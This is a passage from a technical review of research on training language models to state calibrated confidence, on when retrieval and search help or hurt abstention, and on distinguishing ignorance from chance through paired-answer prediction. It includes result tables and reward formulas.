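Averaged over five question sets, this training cut the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.28 to 0.11 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67. The improvement carried over when the prompt asked the tuned model to express its uncertainty in words instead of numbers. GPT-4o estimated the confidence that the phrases implied, and these estimates had an AUROC of 0.68. The researchers also trained Llama to state a confidence in GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had a slightly higher AUROC than GPT-4o's own (0.63 against 0.59). Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal signals, so it must have judged by how doubtful the questions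 and answers looked.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the training target is the share of its sampled attempts that succeed. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the target is 75% for all 16. After answering, the model estimates the chance that its answer is right, and the target is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong.

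Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They compared the confidence it stated after answering to the confidence stated by a version trained with Damani and colleagues' reward.

| Question set | Calibration error: single confidence | Two confidences | AUROC: single confidence | Two confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
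| TriviaQA | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Stating confidence twice improved calibration on the three new kinds of question but hardly improved how well the confidence scores ranked the answers. A 30-billion-parameter model showed smaller gains in calibration on most of the sets except GPQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

The researchers swapped the two targets to test whether the choice mattered. The model was now trained towards 1 or 0 before reasoning, depending on whether that attempt succeeded, and towards the share of successful attempts after the answer. Calibration on maths barely changed in the smaller model, but calibration on the new kinds of question was worse in both models. In theory, only the change after the answer should do lasting harm, because it trains the model to give the same confidence whether or not this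 attempt succeeded. The target before reasoning is noisier than the share of successful attempts but has the same average. The swapped version also had a different first stage of training, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the targets.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also trains the model to state its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The reward penalizes any gap between this and its confidence in the answer when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B, this cut the average calibration error on new kinds of question to 0.16, from 0.20 with Damani and colleagues' reward, but the AUROC stayed at 0.54, close to chance. For the newer Qwen3 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

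The combined reward no longer guarantees honesty. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1 and the model knows only that its answer has a 60% chance of being right, it gets the highest average reward by stating about 48%. A push towards lower numbers would help an overconfident model, but it can't fully explain the improvement, because using only the penalty for wrong answers, which leaves 60% as the best number to state, gave an even lower calibration error of 0.15.

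### Matching the model's own answers

Liu and colleagues, at Yale and Google, train a model to attach a confidence to each sentence. The main reward depends instead on whether that number matches how consistently the model would repeat the content if asked again. Smaller rewards for accuracy and factual calibration keep both from getting worse.

The method also asks the model to predict how many of its confidences will match. If the model predicts a share f and the true share is g, the researchers calculate

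Z = 1 − (f − g)².

When a reply's stated confidences match the true shares more closely than the average reply to that question, the training signal for this part of the reward is multiplied by 1 + Z, where Z measures how close the match is. A model that predicts 90% when the true share is 40% gets a multiplier of 1.75, and a perfect prediction gets 2. Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. In a separate step, another language model turns the numbers into hedges suited to the reader. On average, human judges preferred this wording to the strongest earlier method's 96% of the time.

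Yona, who also worked on this method, and colleagues defend the target because a model can reach it. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, which depends on the model and not on the facts. They accept that some errors would remain. They call a wrong answer that the model gives consistently an "honest mistake" and say that only more knowledge can correct it.

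A faithful model gives the reader, in one reply, roughly what repeated sampling would have shown, so its stated confidence can't reveal an error it makes every time. Most readers would want that confidence to reflect how often the model is right, which seems to favour training on accuracy instead.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

Training on accuracy may not produce a different signal, however. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy and examined what the predictions followed. The questions were multiple-choice, on science and other academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning. This let the researchers calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated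 its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities in nats and M is the number of options. With four options, it works out as follows.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Consistency | Accuracy if A is correct | Accuracy if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 97% | 1% |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
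| 25% each | 0 | 25% | 25% |

The difference matters in the first row, where a model that is sure of A has the same consistency whether A is right or wrong.

The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to each model, with a probe on its final activations, and trained both to predict accuracy from the question and its options. They read the confidence as a number from the probe, and the modified model could no longer answer questions. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn about its accuracy, but not whether it can put this into words. The researchers kept whole topics for testing. In medicine, for example, they trained the models on 18 subjects and tested them on new questions about eye conditions, skin conditions and physiology.

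Before training, the percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of that difference may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written percentage.

The predictions looked weaker on individual questions. For Qwen3.5 9B on the medical test topics, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predicted accuracy was often high on questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

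Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions, so the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic faced medical or academic questions, their predictions correlated more with consistency than with accuracy. The same was true of models trained on medical or academic questions on every set, including arithmetic.

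Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each test question was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. On the medical and academic questions, the models first learned to track consistency, on both training and test topics. With more training, they learned to predict their accuracy on the individual training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the test topics.

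The predictions were not simply copied from the output probabilities. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy.

Their explanation is that a model has two ways to estimate its accuracy. It can use how settled its answer is, which works on any subject. It can also learn from its record that it does badly on a certain kind of question, as an outside observer could, but this helps only with similar questions. The first method can't distinguish a false answer from a true one that is equally settled.

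If this is right, training a model to state its confidence will not generally teach it to flag the errors it makes confidently. A developer can teach it that it is unreliable on skin conditions, but only by testing it on skin conditions or something close to them. On unfamiliar subjects, a model trained on its accuracy would probably state similar confidence to one trained on the spread of its own answers. This matters more as models grow, since Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors do not become rarer with size.

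When nothing else separates right answers from wrong ones, consistency is the best evidence available, so a model that relies on it has not necessarily learned a bad shortcut. But how well consistency predicts correctness depends on the subject. If highly consistent answers are right 95% of the time in trivia and 60% of the time in medicine, a model that learned the trivia rate will be overconfident about medicine. That may be why calibration transfers so poorly to SimpleQA, though nobody has tested this directly on models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward. The experiment by Yax and colleagues also covers only multiple-choice questions and fairly small, compressed models. A model that reasons first might find evidence against an answer that it would otherwise give with confidence.

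### Whether longer reasoning helps

Damani and colleagues found some support for that hope when they compared models with and without the written analysis of what might be wrong. For the version trained only to be right, adding the analysis cut the average calibration error on new kinds of question from 0.46 to 0.39. For the version trained with the confidence penalty, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.21. The analysis helped both versions, but the confidence penalty made a larger difference. The analysis also roughly doubled the length of the replies on HotpotQA.

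The analyses may make existing evidence of doubt easier to use without adding much new evidence. Damani and colleagues trained some classifiers to judge answers from ordinary reasoning and others to judge them from reasoning that included an analysis. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did equally well without it, presumably because it could already detect the weaknesses in the reasoning.

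In the experiment by Finlay and colleagues, models stated their confidence before and after reasoning, and the change shows how much a model gains from its own solution. On new kinds of question, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction but small.

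Other studies suggest that reasoning can make a model worse at signaling uncertainty. Damani and colleagues cite Mei and colleagues, who found that reflection can improve a reasoning model's calibration but that deeper reasoning can also make it more overconfident. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason often makes them worse at abstaining. Yona and colleagues cite several more studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucination, and suggest that rewards for finishing a chain of thought lead a model to justify a wrong answer instead of giving up.

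These findings are compatible if the purpose of the extra text matters more than its length. Reasoning towards an answer produces text that supports the answer, and a right-or-wrong reward does not encourage the model to express doubt. Reasoning about what might be wrong makes stated confidence somewhat more accurate, especially when the model is rewarded for that accuracy.

### What the training costs

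The loss of accuracy is usually small, and was about one percentage point on HotpotQA. It was larger when Lee and Lee used the same reward to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on maths. That model's accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 59.5% for the version rewarded only for correct answers. With Lee and Lee's own reward, accuracy was 56.7%.

Some losses of accuracy have simple causes. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning on maths. Its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only to be right. The model often found the correct answer while reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Instructing it not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

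On new kinds of question, the stated confidence can be too high or too low. The model trained on HotpotQA was overconfident on SimpleQA but very underconfident on a set of common-sense questions, where it got 91% right and had a calibration error of 0.30. Its average confidence there must have been about 61%, so a user who accepted only answers with at least 75% confidence would probably have rejected many correct ones. The version trained only to be right had a calibration error of 0.09 on these questions, but only because the questions were easy and it was nearly certain of every answer.

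Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" instead of stating a number. In one common scheme, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.5, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If it has a 40% chance of being right on each of a hundred questions, it will learn to abstain on all of them, giving up about 40 right answers to avoid about 60 wrong ones. Users differ on whether they would want that exchange, but the developer has to decide during training. A model that abstains on hard questions during training also gets less practice at solving them.

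Damani and colleagues trained a model with this scheme, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. On new kinds of question, it had an AUROC of 0.59 and a calibration error of 0.35. The model trained with the confidence penalty did better, with an AUROC of 0.68 and a calibration error of 0.21. The test favours the penalty, since the other model had never been trained to state a number, and it doesn't show how well that model chose when to abstain. The results of Cheang and colleagues and of Moon are discouraging on that point. The Llama model taught to refuse also refused many questions it could answer, and the trained OLMo model became too cautious at a threshold that wasn't used in its training.

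## What retrieval adds and what it leaves uncertain

A developer who can't train a model to warn reliably when it is uncertain can add source text to the prompt instead. For example, if the prompt includes a page that expands PGGB as PanGenome Graph Builder, the model doesn't have to guess what the acronym means, and anyone who doubts the answer can check the page.

### Four questions about one answer

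A retrieval-based system turns the user's question into a search query, fetches the passages that best match it, adds them to the prompt and has the model write an answer. Each step can fail in its own way. Suppose someone reading a genomics paper asks what PGGB stands for.

| Question to ask | How the answer could be no |
|---|---|
| Did the search find a relevant passage? | It found only pages about the Production Guild of Great Britain |
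| Does the passage suffice? | It mentions PGGB but never expands the letters |
| Does the answer follow from the passage? | The passage has "Builder" and the model writes "Browser" |
| Is the source right? | The page itself has the wrong expansion |

Suppose the answer to the first question is yes with probability 0.9, a relevant passage suffices with probability 0.8, and the answer follows from a sufficient passage with probability 0.95. All three then hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. If the three numbers are overall rates instead, multiplying them isn't justified, because the steps aren't independent: an irrelevant passage can't suffice. The true figure could then be anywhere from 0.65, when no two failures coincide, to 0.80, when they coincide as much as possible.

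*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are models that carry out many steps with tools. Well-calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence in the whole task, because later steps build on earlier ones and their errors are correlated. The chance that the final answer is right can also differ from 0.68. The source may be wrong, which lowers the chance, or the model may know the answer despite poor passages, which raises it.

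Researchers can measure these steps separately, and developers can work on each one separately. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) had two annotators sort the failed searches of commercial models with built-in web search by cause. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about recent changes, 44% of the failures came from a bad query, 40% from poor sources and 16% from misusing good evidence.

A pure language model offers no such breakdown. When ChatGPT expanded PGGB as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", there was no query to reread and no passage to compare with the answer. Nothing in the reply shows whether the training data lacked the right expansion, the model failed to recall it, or the model learned a wrong one from a bad page. A model can also invent sources in a chain of thought that looks like a record of research, as Damani and colleagues' model did when it wrote about a website it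 could not visit.

### Whether the passages suffice

The second question in the table is the hardest to automate, because a passage can be relevant, and even mention everything in the question, without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. A judge can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it while running. But a passage with a false answer also counts as sufficient.

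Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, matched human labels of whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then used it to sort the questions in three test sets by the same criterion and compared how several 2024 models behaved. The passages were insufficient for 55% of the questions in Musique, a test set whose questions combine two to four facts.

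The models often answered wrongly whether or not the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. When the passages were sufficient, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions, so better search alone would not have fixed these errors. When the passages were insufficient, the leading models still answered 35 to 62% of the questions correctly. The researchers believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. A system that declined to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

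Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its accuracy, using a simple classifier trained to predict wrong answers. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, its accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher with the combination than with the model's estimate alone. The combination did not help Gemma 27B on Musique, where that model was right only 18% of the time. The gains suggest that the two signals carry partly different information, and that the model's own estimate is still useful when the system has documents.

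### Whether passages make a model more careful

Adding passages made the models in that study abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. The researchers suggest that any text in the prompt may raise a model's confidence. But part of the drop was appropriate, because the passages answered many of the questions. Gemini also declined every question when it had no passages, so those abstentions gave no indication of which ones it could have answered.

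A newer test, which counts only the questions that a system should decline, suggests the opposite. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a search collection built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. It has 700 questions that the collection can answer and 300 about things added to the game later. On those 300, a model got credit only for admitting that it lacked the information. The table shows averages for 27 models, 13 of them run both with and without reasoning.

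| Condition | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two more searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search made the models more accurate and more likely to decline questions they couldn't answer. Further searches barely improved accuracy and partly reversed the increase in declining. In one example, gpt-oss-120b correctly declined a question about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The reversal can't be attributed entirely to the extra searches, because the prompt for them also included a question about whether the passages were enough to answer, which may have made the model more likely to try.

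Larger models answered more accurately but were no better at abstaining when they should. Three small models fine-tuned to abstain did so correctly more often, but only by declining more questions of every kind. One raised its correct abstentions from 36% to 89% and attempted only 44% of the answerable questions.

Abstaining is easier when the retrieved passages lack the answer than when they support a wrong one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests three small models that were told to abstain when necessary. They answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. A check for conflicts caught more of the misleading passages but also blocked many good answers. A second program, which tested whether one text implied another, recovered some of those answers, but it failed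 when the misleading passage agreed with the answer the model would have given without it.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) addresses such conflicts by scoring the support from the model's memory and from the retrieved passages separately, then measuring how far the two disagree. The paper reports a better balance between answering and abstaining than earlier methods.

Irrelevant documents can lower an agent's accuracy even when the right ones are present. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading agents 41 questions about invented financial documents. The agents first had only the files that contained the answers, then the same files among many others. Accuracy fell for all six, from 82.9% to 78.9% for GPT-5.6 and from 85.2% to 67.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The size of each drop is uncertain because the test is small and an audit found that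 some of its conclusions were sensitive to how the grader marked answers.

### Confidence after a search

A search can also raise a model's confidence without making its answer right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Qwen2.5 3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool and one trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for the two sets of factual questions and a program that runs Python code for the maths problems. The table shows each version's average stated confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

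| Version | Natural Questions (search) | HotpotQA (search) | MATH-500 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 88% | 86% | 97% |
| Prompted to use the tool | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Trained to use the tool | 95% | 97% | 89% |

The search tool had not led to a correct answer on any of these questions, yet the versions that used it were more confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools to feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something, and the model may treat a page that shares words with the question as support for its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares different tasks as well as different tools.

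They also tried to train the overconfidence away with Damani and colleagues' reward for stated confidence, but found a problem. An answer given with 0% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. The small search agent's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. It seems to have learned to give up on doubtful questions and state a confidence near zero.

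Their alternative guarantees at least 1 point for any right answer. If q is the stated confidence, a right answer earns

1 + a[1 − (1 − q)²]

and a wrong one earns −bq², where a and b are positive weights. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at

q = ap / [ap + b(1 − p)].

The best confidence for the model to state equals p, its chance of being right, only when the two weights, a and b, are equal. If a were twice b, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating 75%. In practice, the new reward kept accuracy at 45.5% and cut the calibration error to 0.30, which is still large.

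Web search may also worsen calibration in larger commercial models. Kale gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models 783 questions about facts from before their training data ended. Web search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The other three models also became more accurate and worse calibrated. Kale blames overconfidence, but a model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, which is too little to explain an error of 0.17. Another of Kale's tables lists 131 wrong answers from GPT-5 with search, although 90.7% accuracy implies about 73. These inconsistencies make the sizes of the changes unreliable, though their direction agrees with the experiment on small models.

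Calibration errors are largest on very hard searches. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 544 questions that require finding an obscure Wikipedia subject from several indirect clues. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly, at 35%, and had a calibration error of 48%. Calibration error ranged from 31% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 76% for a model from the Chinese company Meituan, whose researchers built the test. The researchers had removed questions that an earlier agent could answer repeatedly, and a test made of hard questions exposes overconfidence more than everyday use would. Some models also left out the confidence they were supposed to state.

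Confidence was still useful for ranking answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted each question 16 times, choosing its most confident answer gave 24.6% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a single attempt. This also beat a majority vote. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the 16 was correct would have given 38.3%.

Lin and colleagues tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

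### Is retrieval the real solution?

The main argument for retrieval doesn't require the model to be well calibrated, so none of this settles whether developers should look for signals inside a model. Every signal from a language model without retrieval comes from the same weights as the answer, so it can miss an error that the model makes consistently. A retrieved page with the right answer can expose that error.

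Someone other than the model can also check the retrieved page. Sánchez asks that every claim come with a "receipt", a pointer to the specific evidence behind it. A credit analyst who has to sign a report can then open the file and check the claim, though the receipt doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. By contrast, no one can check a stated confidence of 90% from a single answer.

Retrieval can also show when evidence is missing. One question in DeclineCraft is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The passages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer because it covered only those four. A user can verify this by reading the same list.

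These are good reasons to prefer retrieval for documented facts, but the same kind of model still writes the answer. It can misread a passage that contains enough information to answer the question, as Joren and colleagues found, or add a claim that no passage supports. Citations help readers catch these errors only if they open them. An automatic checker saves readers that work but may make the same mistakes as the model.

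Many questions also have answers that no document contains, such as the result of a new calculation, the winner of next year's election or the best reading of an ambiguous contract. Documents can help with all three, but a system with retrieval still has to judge how far to trust its own reasoning, just as a model without retrieval does.

Finally, something may exist even if retrieval finds no evidence of it. Qwen3 32B, given passages on the same question about copper horse armor, replied that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. The armor provides 4 points, but the game's wiki only began documenting it in July 2025, after the search collection ended. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as an abstention, because the model denied that the armor exists instead of saying that it lacked evidence. A person who knows that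 the armor exists will notice the mistake, but a program may pass the answer to another program without detecting the error.

### Deciding when to search

Adaptive retrieval combines the two designs by searching only when needed. Most such systems decide when to search based on the model's own uncertainty, the same signal a language model without retrieval would need in order to abstain. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) describes three well-known methods. FLARE searches when a token's probability falls below a threshold, then rewrites the text using the new passages. DRAGIN also uses token probabilities but ignores common function words, and it writes the query using the model's attention weights. SeaKR estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states and, after searching, picks the passage that reduces that uncertainty most.

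Some systems don't rely on the answering model to decide whether to search. Adaptive-RAG, described in the same paper, uses a separate classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. But a classifier given only the question can't predict whether a particular model will answer correctly without searching unless it was trained on that model's past successes and failures.

A simple signal may be enough if it is accurate. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 adaptive methods in which simple uncertainty scores often matched or beat complex pipelines. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) describes probes that estimate whether a model already knows enough to skip a search. The probes' calibration errors on validation questions were between 0.03 and 0.05 for four versions of Qwen3, including ones with only 1.7 billion parameters.

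Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained the signal into the model's replies in two ways. One version states its confidence after answering and learns from the same reward formula as Damani and colleagues' model. The other writes a marker during its reasoning whenever it is unsure. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns 0 with it. If the answer has probability p of being right, using the marker pays when

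3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p),

which means that p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

The researchers tested each system on 500 questions from each of five factual question sets. A system could search once per question if its signal triggered a search. The table shows how often the systems searched and how often their final answers exactly matched the answer key.

| System | Questions searched | Exact matches |
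|---|---|---|
| Original model, never searching | 0% | 25.9% |
| Original model, always searching | 100% | 28.4% |
| FLARE | 99.0% | 20.8% |
| DRAGIN | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Trained to state confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| Trained to use the marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |

FLARE searched on nearly every question, probably because almost any answer contains a low-probability token, often because of how the answer is worded. The trained versions searched less and scored much higher. Guo, Gu and colleagues credit better uncertainty signals, but on Natural Questions that can't be the main reason. The version that states its confidence searched on 25% of those questions and scored 52.4%, while the original model scored 29.2% without searching. If better-timed searches alone explained the difference, about 93% of them would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Such a high success rate is very unlikely,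 since searching on every question lowered the original model's score to 25.4%. Training must have improved the answers themselves, or at least made their format match the answer key more often.

The signals also improved. Before marker training, a pipeline that combined the marker with a probe sent 15% of the model's wrong answers to a search. After training, it sent 88% of them, and 83% of all the answers it sent were wrong.

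Any search trigger based on the model's uncertainty has the blind spot described earlier, because it won't prompt a search when the model is confident in a wrong birthday. A similar problem arises with facts that have changed. Kale asked the four commercial models 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training, using words such as "current" to suggest that a search was needed. The models searched on 88 to 94% of the questions and got all the rest wrong.

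Searching on every question would remove the need for a trigger, but it uses more resources and can replace good answers with bad ones. In a test by Guo, Gu and colleagues, the original model already knew many of the answers in TriviaQA, and searching on every question cut its exact matches from 54.8% to 43.0%.

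## Telling ignorance from chance

Ignorance, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty that more knowledge would remove, such as uncertainty about a birth date that a search could find. Chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation in the outcome or in the acceptable answers that no further knowledge would remove, as with an upcoming coin toss. A model that is ignorant should search or abstain. If its answers vary only because of chance, it can state the odds or give any acceptable answer.

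### Four cases

A fair coin is the standard example of chance. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. If the coin has already landed under a cup, a model that can't lift the cup still can't do better than 50%, but that 50% now reflects ignorance, because anyone who lifted the cup could learn the result.

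The definitions therefore depend on what counts as available knowledge. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) illustrates this with two classes of object that overlap on one measurement but may be distinguishable with a second. The hidden coin is a case of ignorance if looking under the cup is allowed, and of chance if the model can only be given more training text.

| Question | What would settle it | Why a model's answers vary |
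|---|---|---|
| How will this coin land? | Nothing, before the toss | Chance |
| How did the coin under the cup land? | Lifting the cup | Ignorance that training text can't remove |
| When was this little-known person born? | A birth record | Ignorance |
| Name a US president | There is nothing to settle | Many right answers |

Ignorance and chance are easy to confuse by looking at a model's answers. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday and guesses each day of the year equally often has a semantic entropy of 5.9 nats. A model that is asked to name a US president, knows all 45 people who have held the office, and names each equally often has an entropy of 3.8 nats, although it is never wrong.

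Researchers disagree about how to classify the president question. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) counts having several valid answers as chance. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) treats it as a separate source of uncertainty, because the differences in meaning between the answers aren't noise. On either view, variation among the answers doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

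### Why one answer per question is not enough

A training set could contain a million yes-or-no questions, each appearing once with one answer. The answers could come from fair coin tosses. Alternatively, each question could have a fixed answer that nothing in the question helps to predict, with half of the answers being yes. Both cases produce the same kind of data, so training produces the same kind of model.

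On a new question, the model should predict 50% in both worlds, which is perfectly calibrated in each. If the model also reports how much of its uncertainty is ignorance, the correct figure is zero in the world of coins and the maximum in the world of facts. But the model cannot distinguish the two worlds, so its figure must be wrong in at least one of them.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument using X-rays. A model predicts a 50% chance that a bone will need a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. With only one label per scan, the data look the same in both cases.

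The argument assumes that the model learns only from questions and answers. A language model's training text also explains that coin tosses are random and that everyone has one birthday, so the model could learn to recognise whether a question involves chance or a fact it doesn't know. The argument doesn't rule this out, but there is no guarantee that it works, because it relies on assumptions about the world that may be false.

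### What a second answer reveals

Now suppose each question comes with two independent answers. For a question about a coin, someone tosses the coin twice, and for a question about a fact, two people look up the same fact.

| First and second answer | Fair coins | Fixed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 25% | 50% |
| Yes, no | 25% | 0% |
| No, yes | 25% | 0% |
| No, no | 25% | 50% |

The variance due to ignorance is

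P(yes, yes) − P(yes)².

For the coins, this difference is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the facts it is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The formula works because a question whose true probability of "yes" is q produces two yeses with probability q². Averaging q² over the questions and subtracting the square of the average q gives the variance of q, which measures how much the questions differ in ways the model can't detect.

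The method also works when uncertainty comes from both ignorance and chance. Suppose half the coins land on "yes" 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, but the model can't tell which is which. Two flips of the same coin both land on "yes" with probability (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. Subtracting 0.5² = 0.25 gives 0.09, the variance due to ignorance. The total variance of a 50% prediction is 0.25, which leaves 0.16 for chance.

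### Learning by predicting pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a way to train models. The model learns to predict two independent answers to each question with the usual log loss, and it can see the first answer while predicting the second. The paper compares this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student didn't already know it.

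In use, the model needs no second person. It writes an answer, and a program places that answer in the first position and measures how probable the model finds the same answer in the second. If the probability is p₁ without peeking and p₂ with it, then

variance due to ignorance = p₁(p₂ − p₁)

and

confidence = p₁/p₂.

The first formula gives the same values as before, 0 for the coins and 0.25 for the facts. The second is more useful when there are many possible answers. The table shows what a perfectly trained pair model would produce. Its last row uses the earlier hypothetical example in which 80% of writers repeat a misconception about the brain.

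| Question and answer | p₁ | p₂ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss: "heads" | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Unknown birthday: "15 June" | 0.27% | 100% | 0.003 |
| Name a US president: "Lincoln" | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1 |
| How much of their brain do people use? "Ten percent" | 80% | 80% | 1 |

The method distinguishes the birthday question from the president question, which neither token probability nor semantic entropy can do reliably. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, the share of answers that the original source would never have given is at most one minus the average confidence. For the unknown birthday, this bound is 364/365, which equals the true error rate.

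The last row shows a limit of the guarantee, which concerns what the people who supplied the answers might say. A false belief that many of them hold therefore passes the test. So does an error that the model makes with near-certainty. If the model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 99%, the confidence is at least 0.99, because p₂ can't exceed 100%. A calibrated model would rarely do this, but post-trained models often aren't calibrated.

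### The digits of pi

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on text by training a small, 19-million-parameter transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training answer was a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, which might give its value, its spelling, the length of its name or whether it is even. Early digits came up more often than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others.

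The table shows four statements the model produced about digit 2,506, which it had not learned. The last column, which is not from the experiment, gives the share of the ten possible digits that fit each statement.

| Statement | p₁ | p₂ | Confidence | Digits that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.09 | 10% |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.51% | 1.8% | 0.28 | 30% |
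| "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 | 50% |
| "Sure, that's six" | 0.82% | 3.2% | 0.25 | 10% |

All four have a low p₁, because the model could have said many other things about a digit. Dividing by p₂ removes most of this effect, and the first three confidences are close to the chance that a random digit would fit. The fourth is too high for a pure guess. The model may have partly learned the digit, or its pair predictions may have been imperfect.

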